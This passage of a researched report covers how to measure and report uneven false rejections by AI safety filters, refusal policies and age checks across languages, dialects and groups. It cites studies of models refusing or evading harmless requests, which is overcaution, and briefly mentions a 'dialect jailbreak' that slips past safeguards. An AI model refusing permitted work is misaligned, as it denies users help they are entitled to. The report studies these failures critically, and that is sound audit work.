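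The English and Ukrainian intervals overlap, but two 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison finds a difference. The classifier wrongly flagged 9 of about 700 English messages and 7 of about 160 Ukrainian ones. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, which would normally count as a detected difference. However, the audit had six language groups to compare with English, and a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.8%.

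The kinds of message flagged matter more than the number of flags. The test included minimal-edit contrasts, which keep most of a harmful message but remove the harmful part, such as a request for money. All seven Ukrainian messages that were falsely flagged were of this kind.

| Harmless messages flagged | English | Written in Ukrainian | Translated into Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-edit contrasts | 3 of 111 | 7 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
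| All others | 6 of about 590 | 0 of about 126 | 1 of about 108 |

Part of the gap comes from the mix of messages, because contrasts made up 22% of the harmless Ukrainian messages and 16% of the English ones. With the English mix, the Ukrainian rate would have been about 3.1% instead of 4.3%.

The rest may come from the service or from the way the contrasts were written. Language models wrote all the messages, and it was hard to remove every trace of harm. In a first attempt, Google's Gemini wrote 71 contrasts, and an AI judge decided that 38 were still harmful. Tuzhykov had those rewritten, but he was the only human reviewer, and he checked only the messages that the judge had questioned and a sample of the other Ukrainian ones. Some of the seven flags may therefore have been reasonable.

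The low rate on translated messages doesn't show that the service flags messages evenly, because that set had only 12 contrasts. Even if the service flagged translated contrasts as often as the original Ukrainian ones, there would be about a 7% chance of it flagging none of the 12.

Translating in the other direction would be more informative. An auditor could translate the 36 Ukrainian contrasts into English and ask speakers of both languages to check that the meaning is unchanged. If the service flagged the English versions too, the messages themselves would be the cause. If it flagged only the Ukrainian ones, the case for a language effect would be much stronger. The auditor should run each version several times, since 3.2% of all the messages in the audit got a different decision in at least one of three identical runs.

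Tuteliq arranged the audit through a contractor, which paid for it. Tuteliq also provided free access to the service. Tuzhykov says the company could correct factual errors but had no editorial control.

### What translation can change

A translated test gives every language the same content, which makes the results easy to compare. But translation can turn a harmless message into one that looks harmful. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) gives the example of an Arabic phrase that native speakers understand as exaggerated frustration, roughly "you've scared me off from dating". The literal translation caused a model to label the meme hateful. An auditor who used the translation would count a false flag that the original might not have triggered.

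Translation can also leave out the messages that matter most. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native speakers adapt the English cases for *Multilingual HateCheck*, the test set used for the other ten languages in Sabadin and colleagues' study. The adapted tests omit reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. They read more naturally than literal translations, but their results are harder to compare with those for English because the English test includes a difficult category that the others lack.

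Careful human editing may solve much of the problem with machine-translated test prompts. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Some prompts were machine translations that bilingual annotators had corrected, and others came from native speakers writing about local topics. Compared with English, the models' average score for detecting harmful prompts was 5.7 points lower on the edited translations and 6.1 points lower on the native speakers' prompts. However, the score measures how well a model ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so the rate of false flags at a given threshold could still differ between the two kinds of prompt.

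Even when native speakers write the prompts, people can disagree about which ones are harmless. Annotators disagreed more about cultural topics than general ones. For example, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others didn't. Tasawong and colleagues labelled such prompts "sensitive" but treated them as safe when scoring the models, so flagging one counted as an error.

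How closely harmless messages resemble harmful ones can affect a classifier's score more than who wrote them. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to separate harmful English prompts from harmless ones, then tested it on machine translations. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the classifier scored 1.000 in English and 0.977 in Amharic (0.5 is chance). When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, it scored 0.997 in English but 0.561 in Amharic.

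Bad translation probably explains some of the fall, since Amharic had the worst translations of the nine languages. It can't easily explain all of it, because Telugu and Vietnamese had almost equal translation quality scores, but Telugu's result fell by 0.21 and Vietnamese's by 0.02. The classifier was a research tool rather than a working filter, so the figures don't transfer to guard models. Still, an auditor who had used only the easy prompts would have reported almost no gap between English and Amharic.

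## Measuring uneven refusals and age checks in AI assistants

An AI assistant also makes a false rejection when it declines a harmless request. Suppose a Muslim user asks about fasting during Ramadan and gets a refusal. The cause could be the user's religion, the group the request is about, or the wording. If it is the user's religion, only Muslim users are affected. If it is the group the request is about, a Christian teacher preparing a lesson on Islam is affected too, and if it is the wording, anyone who writes that way could get the same refusal. An audit can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

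### Who is asking

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same tasks with different personas. They wrote 15 personas, each with one attribute of gender, race, religion or disability, and gave them to 16 small and medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had to rate how offensive a text was, rate how polite it was, or decide whether one sentence followed from another. All three tasks are harmless, so every refusal was false.

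The researchers also phrased the instructions in nine ways. Testing every persona with every phrasing would have required 135 versions of each text, so they chose ten combinations at random for each text. This still spread the personas and phrasings evenly across about 127,000 prompts per model.

On average, the models refused 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 1.4% of the logic prompts. The offensiveness average is misleading because two old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, refused 77% and 87% of those prompts. The other 14 models averaged about 5%, and one refused nothing. Newer Llama and Qwen models generally refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2%, compared with 0.2% for the earlier Gemma 7B.

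Adding a persona often raised the refusal rate. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and none without. Black personas had the highest rate, 14.7%, and able-bodied personas the lowest, 4.2%. But white personas came second, at 12.3%, so much of the difference seems to come from mentioning race. The gap between black and white personas is a better guide to unequal treatment than the gap between black and able-bodied personas.

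Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas, because the choice of model and task matters more. That is a good reason to test several models and tasks. The remaining effect can still harm users, since someone with only one assistant doesn't benefit from another's low refusal rate.

The study is also an imperfect test of whether refusals depend on who is asking, because its prompts assign the persona to the model rather than to the user. Some refusals were therefore refusals to play the persona, in which the model replied that an AI has no personal opinions.

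### Whom the request is about

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) turned 800 harmful requests into templates, such as one for an essay on why members of a group shouldn't have important jobs in technology companies. They inserted 41 groups into each template in turn: five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, testing Gemini with its optional safety filter both on and off.

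Refusal is the right answer to these requests, so the gaps between groups show uneven protection rather than uneven false rejection. The models refused most often when the targets were Mexicans, Jews or transgender people, and least often when they were Americans, Canadians, French people, Taoists, men or women. The same model might refuse to write stereotypes about Mexicans but write them about the French. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, with no statistically significant difference between the five gender groups.

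Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combinations of identities, such as Mexican men. When one identity was often refused and the other rarely, the combination's refusal rate was generally close to the higher of the two.

A model that is cautious about a group can also refuse harmless requests that mention it. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. On a set built around hate speech, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The older Llama 3 8B refused to answer a message whose writer was proud to be Jewish.

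These refusals affect members of the group most, because people often ask about their own communities. Suppose a model refuses 16% of harmless prompts that mention a community and 8% of all others. If 20% of members' harmless prompts mention the community but only 2% of other people's do, the model refuses 9.6% of members' harmless prompts and 8.2% of everyone else's. It would produce this gap without any information about who the users were.

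More refusals didn't necessarily mean more protection. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.19% of harmful prompts about Jewish people and 0.04% of those about Muslims, both very low rates. Protection was much worse for some other groups. Airavata, a small Indian model, complied with 9% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in the audit.

### How the mix of prompts distorts a refusal rate

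A group can have a high refusal rate simply because more of the test prompts about it are harmful. In this invented example, a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 60% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 700 | 500 |
| Harmful prompts | 300 | 500 |
| Refusals | 215 | 325 |
| Raw refusal rate | 21.5% | 32.5% |
| Adjusted refusal rate | 27% | 27% |

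The raw rates differ by 11 points although the model treats the groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the mix of prompts in the test as a whole:

adjusted rate = refusal rate on the group's harmless prompts × harmless share of all prompts + refusal rate on its harmful prompts × harmful share of all prompts

In the example, 60% of all prompts are harmless, so both groups have a corrected rate of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%. In the real audit, the correction changed group rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

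The adjusted rate still counts both wrong and correct refusals, so an auditor interested in false rejections should report the refusal rate on harmless prompts separately. Neither rate corrects for differences among the harmless prompts, which may look more like harmful requests when they are about one group than when they are about another.

The two kinds of error need separate figures for another reason. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Four models illustrate the range on one of the test sets:

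| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than Llama 3 8B and also gave many more harmful answers. Its developers could probably reduce both kinds of error, so they couldn't justify its false rejections as necessary for safety.

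### How the request is worded

People can reveal who they are through dialect without stating it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared dialect with stated identity, using 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond to each opening in a single sentence.

Three versions of the prompt began with a short biography of a sales executive, who was a black, white or Singaporean man. Three others had no biography and gave the instruction in different dialects, one each in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) and standard American English (the control). The Wikipedia text was the same in every version.

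Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to do the task 1,743 times, but only 38 of these failures were outright refusals. The other 1,705, or 97.8%, were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. With about 2,200 answers for each version, the evasions divide as follows:

| Version of the prompt | Evasions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States that the user is black | 630 | 29% |
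| States that the user is white or Singaporean (two versions together) | 848 | 19% |
| African American English, no biography | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 1% |

An auditor who counted only outright refusals would have found 38 failures instead of 1,743 and misidentified the worst-served group. The white biography produced the most outright refusals, 15, but the black one produced by far the most evasions.

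Haq and Saldías call the low rates in dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safeguards. The counts support this for Singlish but not for African American English, which led to slightly more evasions than standard English without a biography. Most of the drop came from removing the biography.

It is also unclear how many of the evasions were related to safety. The model received only half a sentence, so asking for the rest could be reasonable. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the biographies differed by a single word and the one describing a black person still raised the chance of a failure by 7.5 percentage points compared with the one describing a white person.

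Even a complete count of refusals and evasions leaves out differences in the answers users do get. When the prompt was about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the versions with black and Singaporean biographies mostly produced vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while the dialect versions produced answers that mentioned his corruption conviction and time in prison.

The dialect results rest on a one-sentence instruction in each dialect, so a reader can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of that sentence. Haq and Saldías drafted the instructions with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guides, but no native speakers wrote them. A better test would use dozens of instructions written by different speakers.

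### How well stated identities represent real users

Few people tell an assistant their race before they ask a question. Tests that state an identity can show that a cue changes a model's behaviour, but not how many real users get worse service because of it. Stating an identity raised Gemma's evasion rate from 4% to between about 19% and 29%, so a test that relied on biographies would greatly exaggerate how often Gemma evades questions from users who say nothing about themselves.

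Stated identities are more realistic in some settings. Users do mention their background when it bears on a question, and some attributes, such as being new to English, come up naturally. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may carry that information into later ones. Haq and Saldías cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short user biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate when the biography described a user with little education or poor English, and they withheld information from these users more often.

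A biography leaves out most of what distinguishes real users, including the subjects they raise, their spelling and how they react to a first refusal. An auditor could include more of these differences by recruiting people from each group, giving them the same goals and letting them write their own requests. If one group got more refusals, the auditor could look for the cause by editing that group's requests one change at a time and checking whether the gap closes. The edits could include removing stated identities, rewriting the requests in standard English and changing the group they mention.

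All the models in these studies are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The studies are more useful as designs to copy than as estimates for current assistants.

### When the grader is uneven

Each of these results depends on a grader, usually a list of phrases or another language model, that classifies answers as refusals or not. If the grader makes more mistakes on answers to one group, it can create a false gap in refusal rates or hide a real one.

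Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues looked for answers that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A list of such phrases works poorly across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite. A grader that searches for "I cannot" would miss many of these indirect refusals and make the models look more helpful than they were. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, some answers began with a warning and then gave partly harmful instructions. The same grader might count these answers as refusals.

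The institutes used a language model to grade answers and had people check its grades in each language. They measured the share of answers that the model and the people graded differently. That figure combines refusals the model missed with answers it wrongly marked as refusals, so two languages could have the same disagreement rate but opposite errors. Most languages also had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

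Language models seem to grade explicit refusals better than subtler qualities. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found relatively strong agreement between models on explicit refusals and weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. Al Hasan and Biswas got similar false-refusal rates from two graders, but substantially different rates of harmful compliance. But agreement between graders is only weak evidence of accuracy, because models may make the same mistakes.

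Checking an automated grader against human labels in one language doesn't show that it is accurate in another. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that used GPT-4 to grade Arabic answers without any human labels, relying on GPT-4's record in English. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers reviewed translations that had gone through automated quality control and judged 95.9% valid in Nepali but only 46.6% in Tamil. They were checking translations, not refusals, but a safety grader could be just as uneven across languages.

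### Error rates from MLCommons

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's grader flagged 37.9% of safe answers as violations and missed 16.4% of real violations. The benchmark uses prompts that people have written to get around a model's safeguards, and the answers are often disguised or in unusual formats. MLCommons, the consortium that publishes the benchmark, chose to keep misses low, which tends to increase false flags.

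The rates come from 859 human-labelled answers. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed closely on the final verdicts, but only one person labelled the other 819. Maple and colleagues give no error rates by language or by the group an answer concerns.

The grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in the labelled set, but that rate can't hold for the benchmark's own results. If it did, the benchmark would have reported at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, even if every answer were safe. It reported only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% for ordinary prompts, so the grader must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers there. Its error rate evidently depends on the material, so an auditor who compares groups needs labelled answers from every group.

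### Checking the grader group by group

An auditor can do this in three steps:

1. For each group, draw one random sample from the answers that the grader marked as refusals and another from the answers it didn't.
2. Ask at least two people who know the language or dialect to label both samples without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Correct each group's refusal rate with the formula below.

corrected rate = share marked as refusals × share of those that really are + share not marked × share of those that the grader missed

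Suppose an assistant refuses 5% of harmless requests in both English and another language, but the grader is less accurate in the second:

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked as refusals | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| Of those, real refusals | 83% | 38% |
| Of the rest, missed refusals | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Corrected refusal rate | 5% | 5% |

Using the grader alone would produce a measured gap of 3.5 points where none exists. A grader that made different errors could hide a real gap, for example by missing polite refusals in the language where the assistant refuses most.

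The answers not marked as refusals need the larger sample because they make up most of the total. If people label 300 of them in the second language and find five missed refusals, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 3.8%. That uncertainty alone leaves the corrected rate between about 4% and 7%. A small check can therefore reveal a bad grader but may be too imprecise to rule out a gap of two percentage points.

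### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Age prediction differs from a persona test because the system actually guesses who is asking and then changes what the user can do. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the user's stated age, the account's age, the usual times of activity and patterns of use over time to estimate whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

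OpenAI applies the teen protections when its age-prediction model isn't confident or has incomplete information. This policy means fewer minors are treated as adults, but more adults are wrongly restricted. New users may be especially exposed because their accounts have little history. The risk may also be higher for adults who use ChatGPT late at night, as shift workers might, or who ask about teenage subjects, as parents and teachers might.

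An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor keeps their account but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. A novelist writing a war story could be refused help with ordinary work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes further changes, such as break reminders and prompts that steer users away from homework shortcuts. The move also has a benefit, since teen accounts show no advertisements.

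An adult can restore full access by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that verifies identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If it confirms that the user is at least 18, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

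In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to the current help page, only adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time. For others, the option varies by account. A fault in the mobile apps also shows the option to some people who can't use it.

Those who can use it may still fail, since selfie and document checks wrongly reject people too. Others won't try, like one user quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* who would rather delete the account than provide a selfie. These individual complaints can't show how common the problem is.

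### What OpenAI has published about accuracy

OpenAI's announcement and help page give no accuracy figures for age prediction, either overall or by group. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system classified roughly 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people.

The 12% is the share of minors misclassified as adults, and it is almost no guide to how many adults end up in teen mode. Suppose the scores for minors and adults follow bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold misses 12% of minors. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the system wrongly flags about 20% of adults. At three standard deviations it flags about 3%, and at four about 0.2%.

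OpenAI could estimate the missing rate by inviting a random sample of users to verify their ages. Outside researchers could also measure it, because ChatGPT's settings show whether an account counts as under 18. They could recruit adults, confirm their ages independently and ask how ChatGPT classifies their accounts. They would also need to ask about earlier verification, since a successful appeal removes the evidence of a mistake. With a few thousand people in each group, they could compare the rates for young and older adults, day and night workers, or new and long-standing users.

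OpenAI has begun to publish some related results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In August 2026 it announced new evaluations for users under 18, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. These evaluations measure how well a model follows the rules for teenagers, but not how often those rules are applied to adults.

### Age estimates by sex and region of birth

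When an adult appeals with only a selfie, the decision presumably depends on software that estimates age from a face. NIST tests such software separately from face recognition and compares results by age, sex and region of birth. It uses "false positive" for a person below the age limit whom the software estimates to be above it, and "false negative" for an adult wrongly rejected because the software estimates them to be below the limit.

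Services often add a safety margin to their age limit. Under a rule called Challenge 25, a service for adults accepts only people whose estimated age is at least 25. This stops more minors, but even perfectly accurate software would turn away every adult aged 18 to 24, who would then need another way to prove their age.

NIST's May 2026 results for age estimation show progress but also large gaps. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate under Challenge 25, at 1.7%. An algorithm from Onfido had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women, the lowest so far, and 12.8% for men, the second-lowest. It made this error, underestimating a person's age, about twice as often for men as for women. The article gives no age or threshold for the Onfido figures, so they can't be compared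 with Dermalog's.

Errors also vary by region of birth. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that an algorithm from the company ROC set records for several groups in February 2026. Its age estimates were off by an average of 2.5 years for South Asian women and West African men, and 2.9 years for West African women.

Small differences in the average error can mean large differences in false rejections. Suppose a service accepts anyone whose estimated age is at least 18, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age:

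| True age | Wrongly rejected if the average error is 2.5 years | Wrongly rejected if it is 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 32% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 5.5% |

People in the second group are only slightly more likely to be turned away at 20, but about four times as likely at 25. Real estimates can also be too high or too low on average for a particular group, which would change these rates further. An audit should therefore report false rejections at each age for each group, not just the average error in years.

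A buyer also can't assume that an algorithm that works well for one group will work well for another. NIST found in 2024 that no single algorithm stood out, and that accuracy depended on image quality, sex, region of birth, age and the interactions among them. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) also examines skin type and the effect of glasses. Persona isn't among the developers with results in the August 2025 edition of that report. It may use another company's algorithm, but NIST's figures don't measure how often ChatGPT's appeal route fails, or for whom.

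## Reporting uneven error in an alignment evaluation

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, such as by declining dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones. Developers often publish the results in a system card. If the system includes a filter, a refusal policy or an age check, the card should include enough figures for readers to work out who gets most of the wrong rejections, and a page of counts is usually enough.

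### What the report should contain

The report should first identify the check, including its software version, its threshold and what happens to flagged items. An error rate applies only to that version at that threshold.

The report should then list the groups and conditions that the evaluators compared, how they assigned people or messages to each, and how many cases each contains. For text, readers also need to know who wrote the messages, who labelled them harmless and how often the labellers disagreed. Otherwise they can't tell whether a high rate of false flags comes from a bad filter or a difficult test.

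The report should give both error rates for each group, with confidence intervals and the counts behind them. The counts let readers calculate whichever measure of the gap between groups they prefer. It should also name the worst-served group and give each group's share of all false rejections beside its share of the people or messages tested.

These rates describe only the first decision, so the report should also include how many people appealed, how many succeeded, how long appeals took, and how many legitimate people or harmless messages stayed blocked. It should end with a list of the groups that nobody measured and the reasons, because readers can easily assume that a group missing from the report had no problems.

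### A filter in four languages

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 27,300 harmless messages in four languages. The filter wrongly flags 75 of them, and the developer reports a false-flag rate of 0.27%. This table gives the figures behind that rate, along with the results of a test on harmful messages and of human review. All the numbers are invented.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
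| Harmless messages | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| False-flag rate | 0.20% | 0.30% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 95% interval | 0.15–0.27% | 0.18–0.49% | 0.65–1.54% | 0–1.26% |
| Share of harmless messages | 73% | 18% | 7% | 1% |
| Share of all wrong flags | 53% | 20% | 27% | 0% |
| Harmful messages missed | 200 of 2,000 | 60 of 500 | 44 of 400 | 42 of 60 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 12% | 11% | 70% |
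| 95% interval | 8.8–11.4% | 9.4–15.1% | 8.3–14.4% | 57–80% |
| Harmless messages still blocked after review | 10 (0.05%) | 5 (0.10%) | 15 (0.75%) | 0 |

The headline rate is close to the English rate because nearly three-quarters of the harmless messages are in English. Harmless Hindi messages are five times as likely as English ones to be wrongly flagged. The bottom of the Hindi interval, 0.65%, is well above the top of the English one, 0.27%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

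The headline rate also depends on the mix of languages the developer tested. It would rise to 0.38% if all four languages had equal weight, and it would be 0.6% on a service with equal numbers of English and Hindi messages. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that no way of averaging is right for every purpose and that the choice should depend on the claim being made. A developer who wants to say how often the filter errs on a typical message should therefore weight the languages by their share of real traffic.

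The zero for Yoruba means little because the test included only 300 Yoruba messages. The true rate could be as high as 1.3% by the Wilson interval, or 1.2% by an exact calculation, so Yoruba could even have the highest error rate of the languages tested. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of Yoruba messages, as it does in Hindi, a test of this size would still find no errors about 5% of the time.

The filter misses 70% of harmful Yoruba messages, so the zero may arise because the filter barely recognises the language.

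Human review widens the gap between Hindi and English. Reviewers restore 30 of the 40 English messages but only five of the 20 Hindi ones, perhaps because few reviewers read Hindi. After review, a harmless Hindi message is 15 times as likely as a harmless English one to be blocked, and Hindi messages make up half of the 30 harmless messages still blocked.

The report should also list the groups that the evaluation didn't measure. For example, if the developer tested Hindi only in Devanagari script and didn't compare dialects of English, the report should state both limits.

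### What existing standards ask for

Biometric testers already have an international standard for comparing groups, ISO's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). The vote to approve it was unanimous, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*. The standard's two editors, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, also worked on tests for the US Department of Homeland Security.

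The standard requires testers to write a test plan before they collect results. The plan must specify the groups, the error rates, the measures of the gap and the size of gap that interests them. It must also specify how they will record people's groups and how many people they need. A tester who has published such a plan can't try several groupings afterwards and quietly choose the most flattering.

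The standard's reporting rules cover most of the items in the four-language table. They deal with the test's design, the intended use, the people tested, the differences between groups, the trade-off between the two kinds of error, the threshold policy and the handling of exceptions. Testers must also note any difference between the test conditions and the conditions in which people will use the system. The measurements include failed captures and the time each transaction takes, so testers can record some of the burden on users as well as the errors.

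ISO advises testers not to guess a person's group from the photo that the software compares, because a distorting lens could affect both the guess and the similarity score and so create a false link between them. This advice applies equally well to text. When software guesses a writer's dialect from a message, as in the study by Sap and colleagues, unusual spelling could change both the guess and the filter's score, creating a similar false link.

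The standard needs some additions for AI safeguards. It assumes that testers know whose face is in each photo, but an evaluator of a text filter has to rely on disputed labels. It doesn't cover age estimation. It also sets no limit on the gap in error rates between groups, leaving that to regulators and buyers.

Researchers in machine learning have made similar proposals for AI models in general. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that developers publish a short document with each model, stating what it is for and how it performs for each relevant group, for overlapping groups and under different conditions, such as the type of camera. One of their two worked examples was a classifier for toxic comments. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), Solon Barocas and colleagues added that the choice of groups,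 data and measures can change the result of such a breakdown, and that evaluators should explain their choices.

A model card describes a model, so a developer could fill one in properly and still leave out what happens to people who are wrongly flagged. Whoever runs the service has to report that part.

Wu and Bodhwani's proposal, which includes a survey of 70 works, comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems represent the variety of people's preferences instead of a single average. They recommend that researchers state the goal of every result, whose preferences it measures, how they sampled those people, how they collected the judgements and the model's answers, and which measure tests the claim. For any conclusion about a subgroup, researchers should also report the number of people in it and the uncertainty.

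Their argument for this uses an example in which two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In the first group 80% choose option A, and in the second 20% do. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A filter's total number of flags can mislead in the same way if the filter flags too much in one language and too little in another.

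Wu and Bodhwani's survey is about representing opinions, but their question of whose judgement defines success also applies to wrongful rejections. Researchers who count a message as harmless because three English-speaking annotators said so should tell readers that.

### Who could require these figures

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act come close to requiring such reports for systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 13* requires a system's instructions to state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to give accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. The instructions go to the organisations that use the system and the documentation is for the authorities, so neither provision makes the figures public. Neither mentions sample sizes or intervals, and a provider might satisfy both with a single accuracy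 figure for each group.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems in the first category that are on the market before December 2027 are covered only if they are substantially modified later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

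Many everyday checks fall outside the high-risk category for biometrics. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the examples of age estimation, content moderation and face verification for an online bank login. Searching security-camera images for a burglary suspect falls within the category, but using a camera at a stadium entrance to look for banned fans does not, because visitors actively step in front of the camera. A system outside the category may still be high-risk for another reason, such as being used to decide who gets public benefits.

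The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more useful for text filters. It requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation (European Commission). Very large platforms must also break these figures down by each official language of the member states (text of the law, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). They must report twice a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

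In the four-language example, this duty would produce separate figures for English and Spanish but not for Yoruba or Hindi, the language with the clearest problem. Neither is an official language of an EU country, although many people in the EU speak them.

Before transparency reports had a common format, the Berlin research institute HIIG found that platforms often gave figures for moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions without connecting them, so readers couldn't follow cases from one stage to the next. The new template records how many complaints a platform received and whether it upheld or reversed its decisions, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

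DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* says platforms' reports rarely include proper evaluation measures. It cites experts whom Facebook commissioned in 2019. They wanted the company to publish the share of its flags that were correct and the share of violations it caught. They also warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure.

Even without a law, a government department or a company choosing a guard model could ask for the four-language table in its contract and set the largest gap it will accept. NIST's identity guidelines already take a somewhat similar approach to face checks.

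### Objections to reporting by group

Developers may object that they would have to collect sensitive data, which someone could steal or misuse. This concern is serious for race, religion and disability, but much weaker for language, age and sex, which EU data protection law doesn't class as sensitive. Evaluators can avoid collecting this data from ordinary users by recruiting volunteers who agree to share it, as the GSA did for its study of identity checks, or by submitting the same request in two dialects.

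EU law has also become more permissive. Article 4a of the Digital Omnibus allows, but does not require, providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Anyone who uses the article must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be good enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and not share it with other parties. The ban on sharing might stop an outside auditor from inspecting individual records, but it shouldn't stop anyone from publishing counts.

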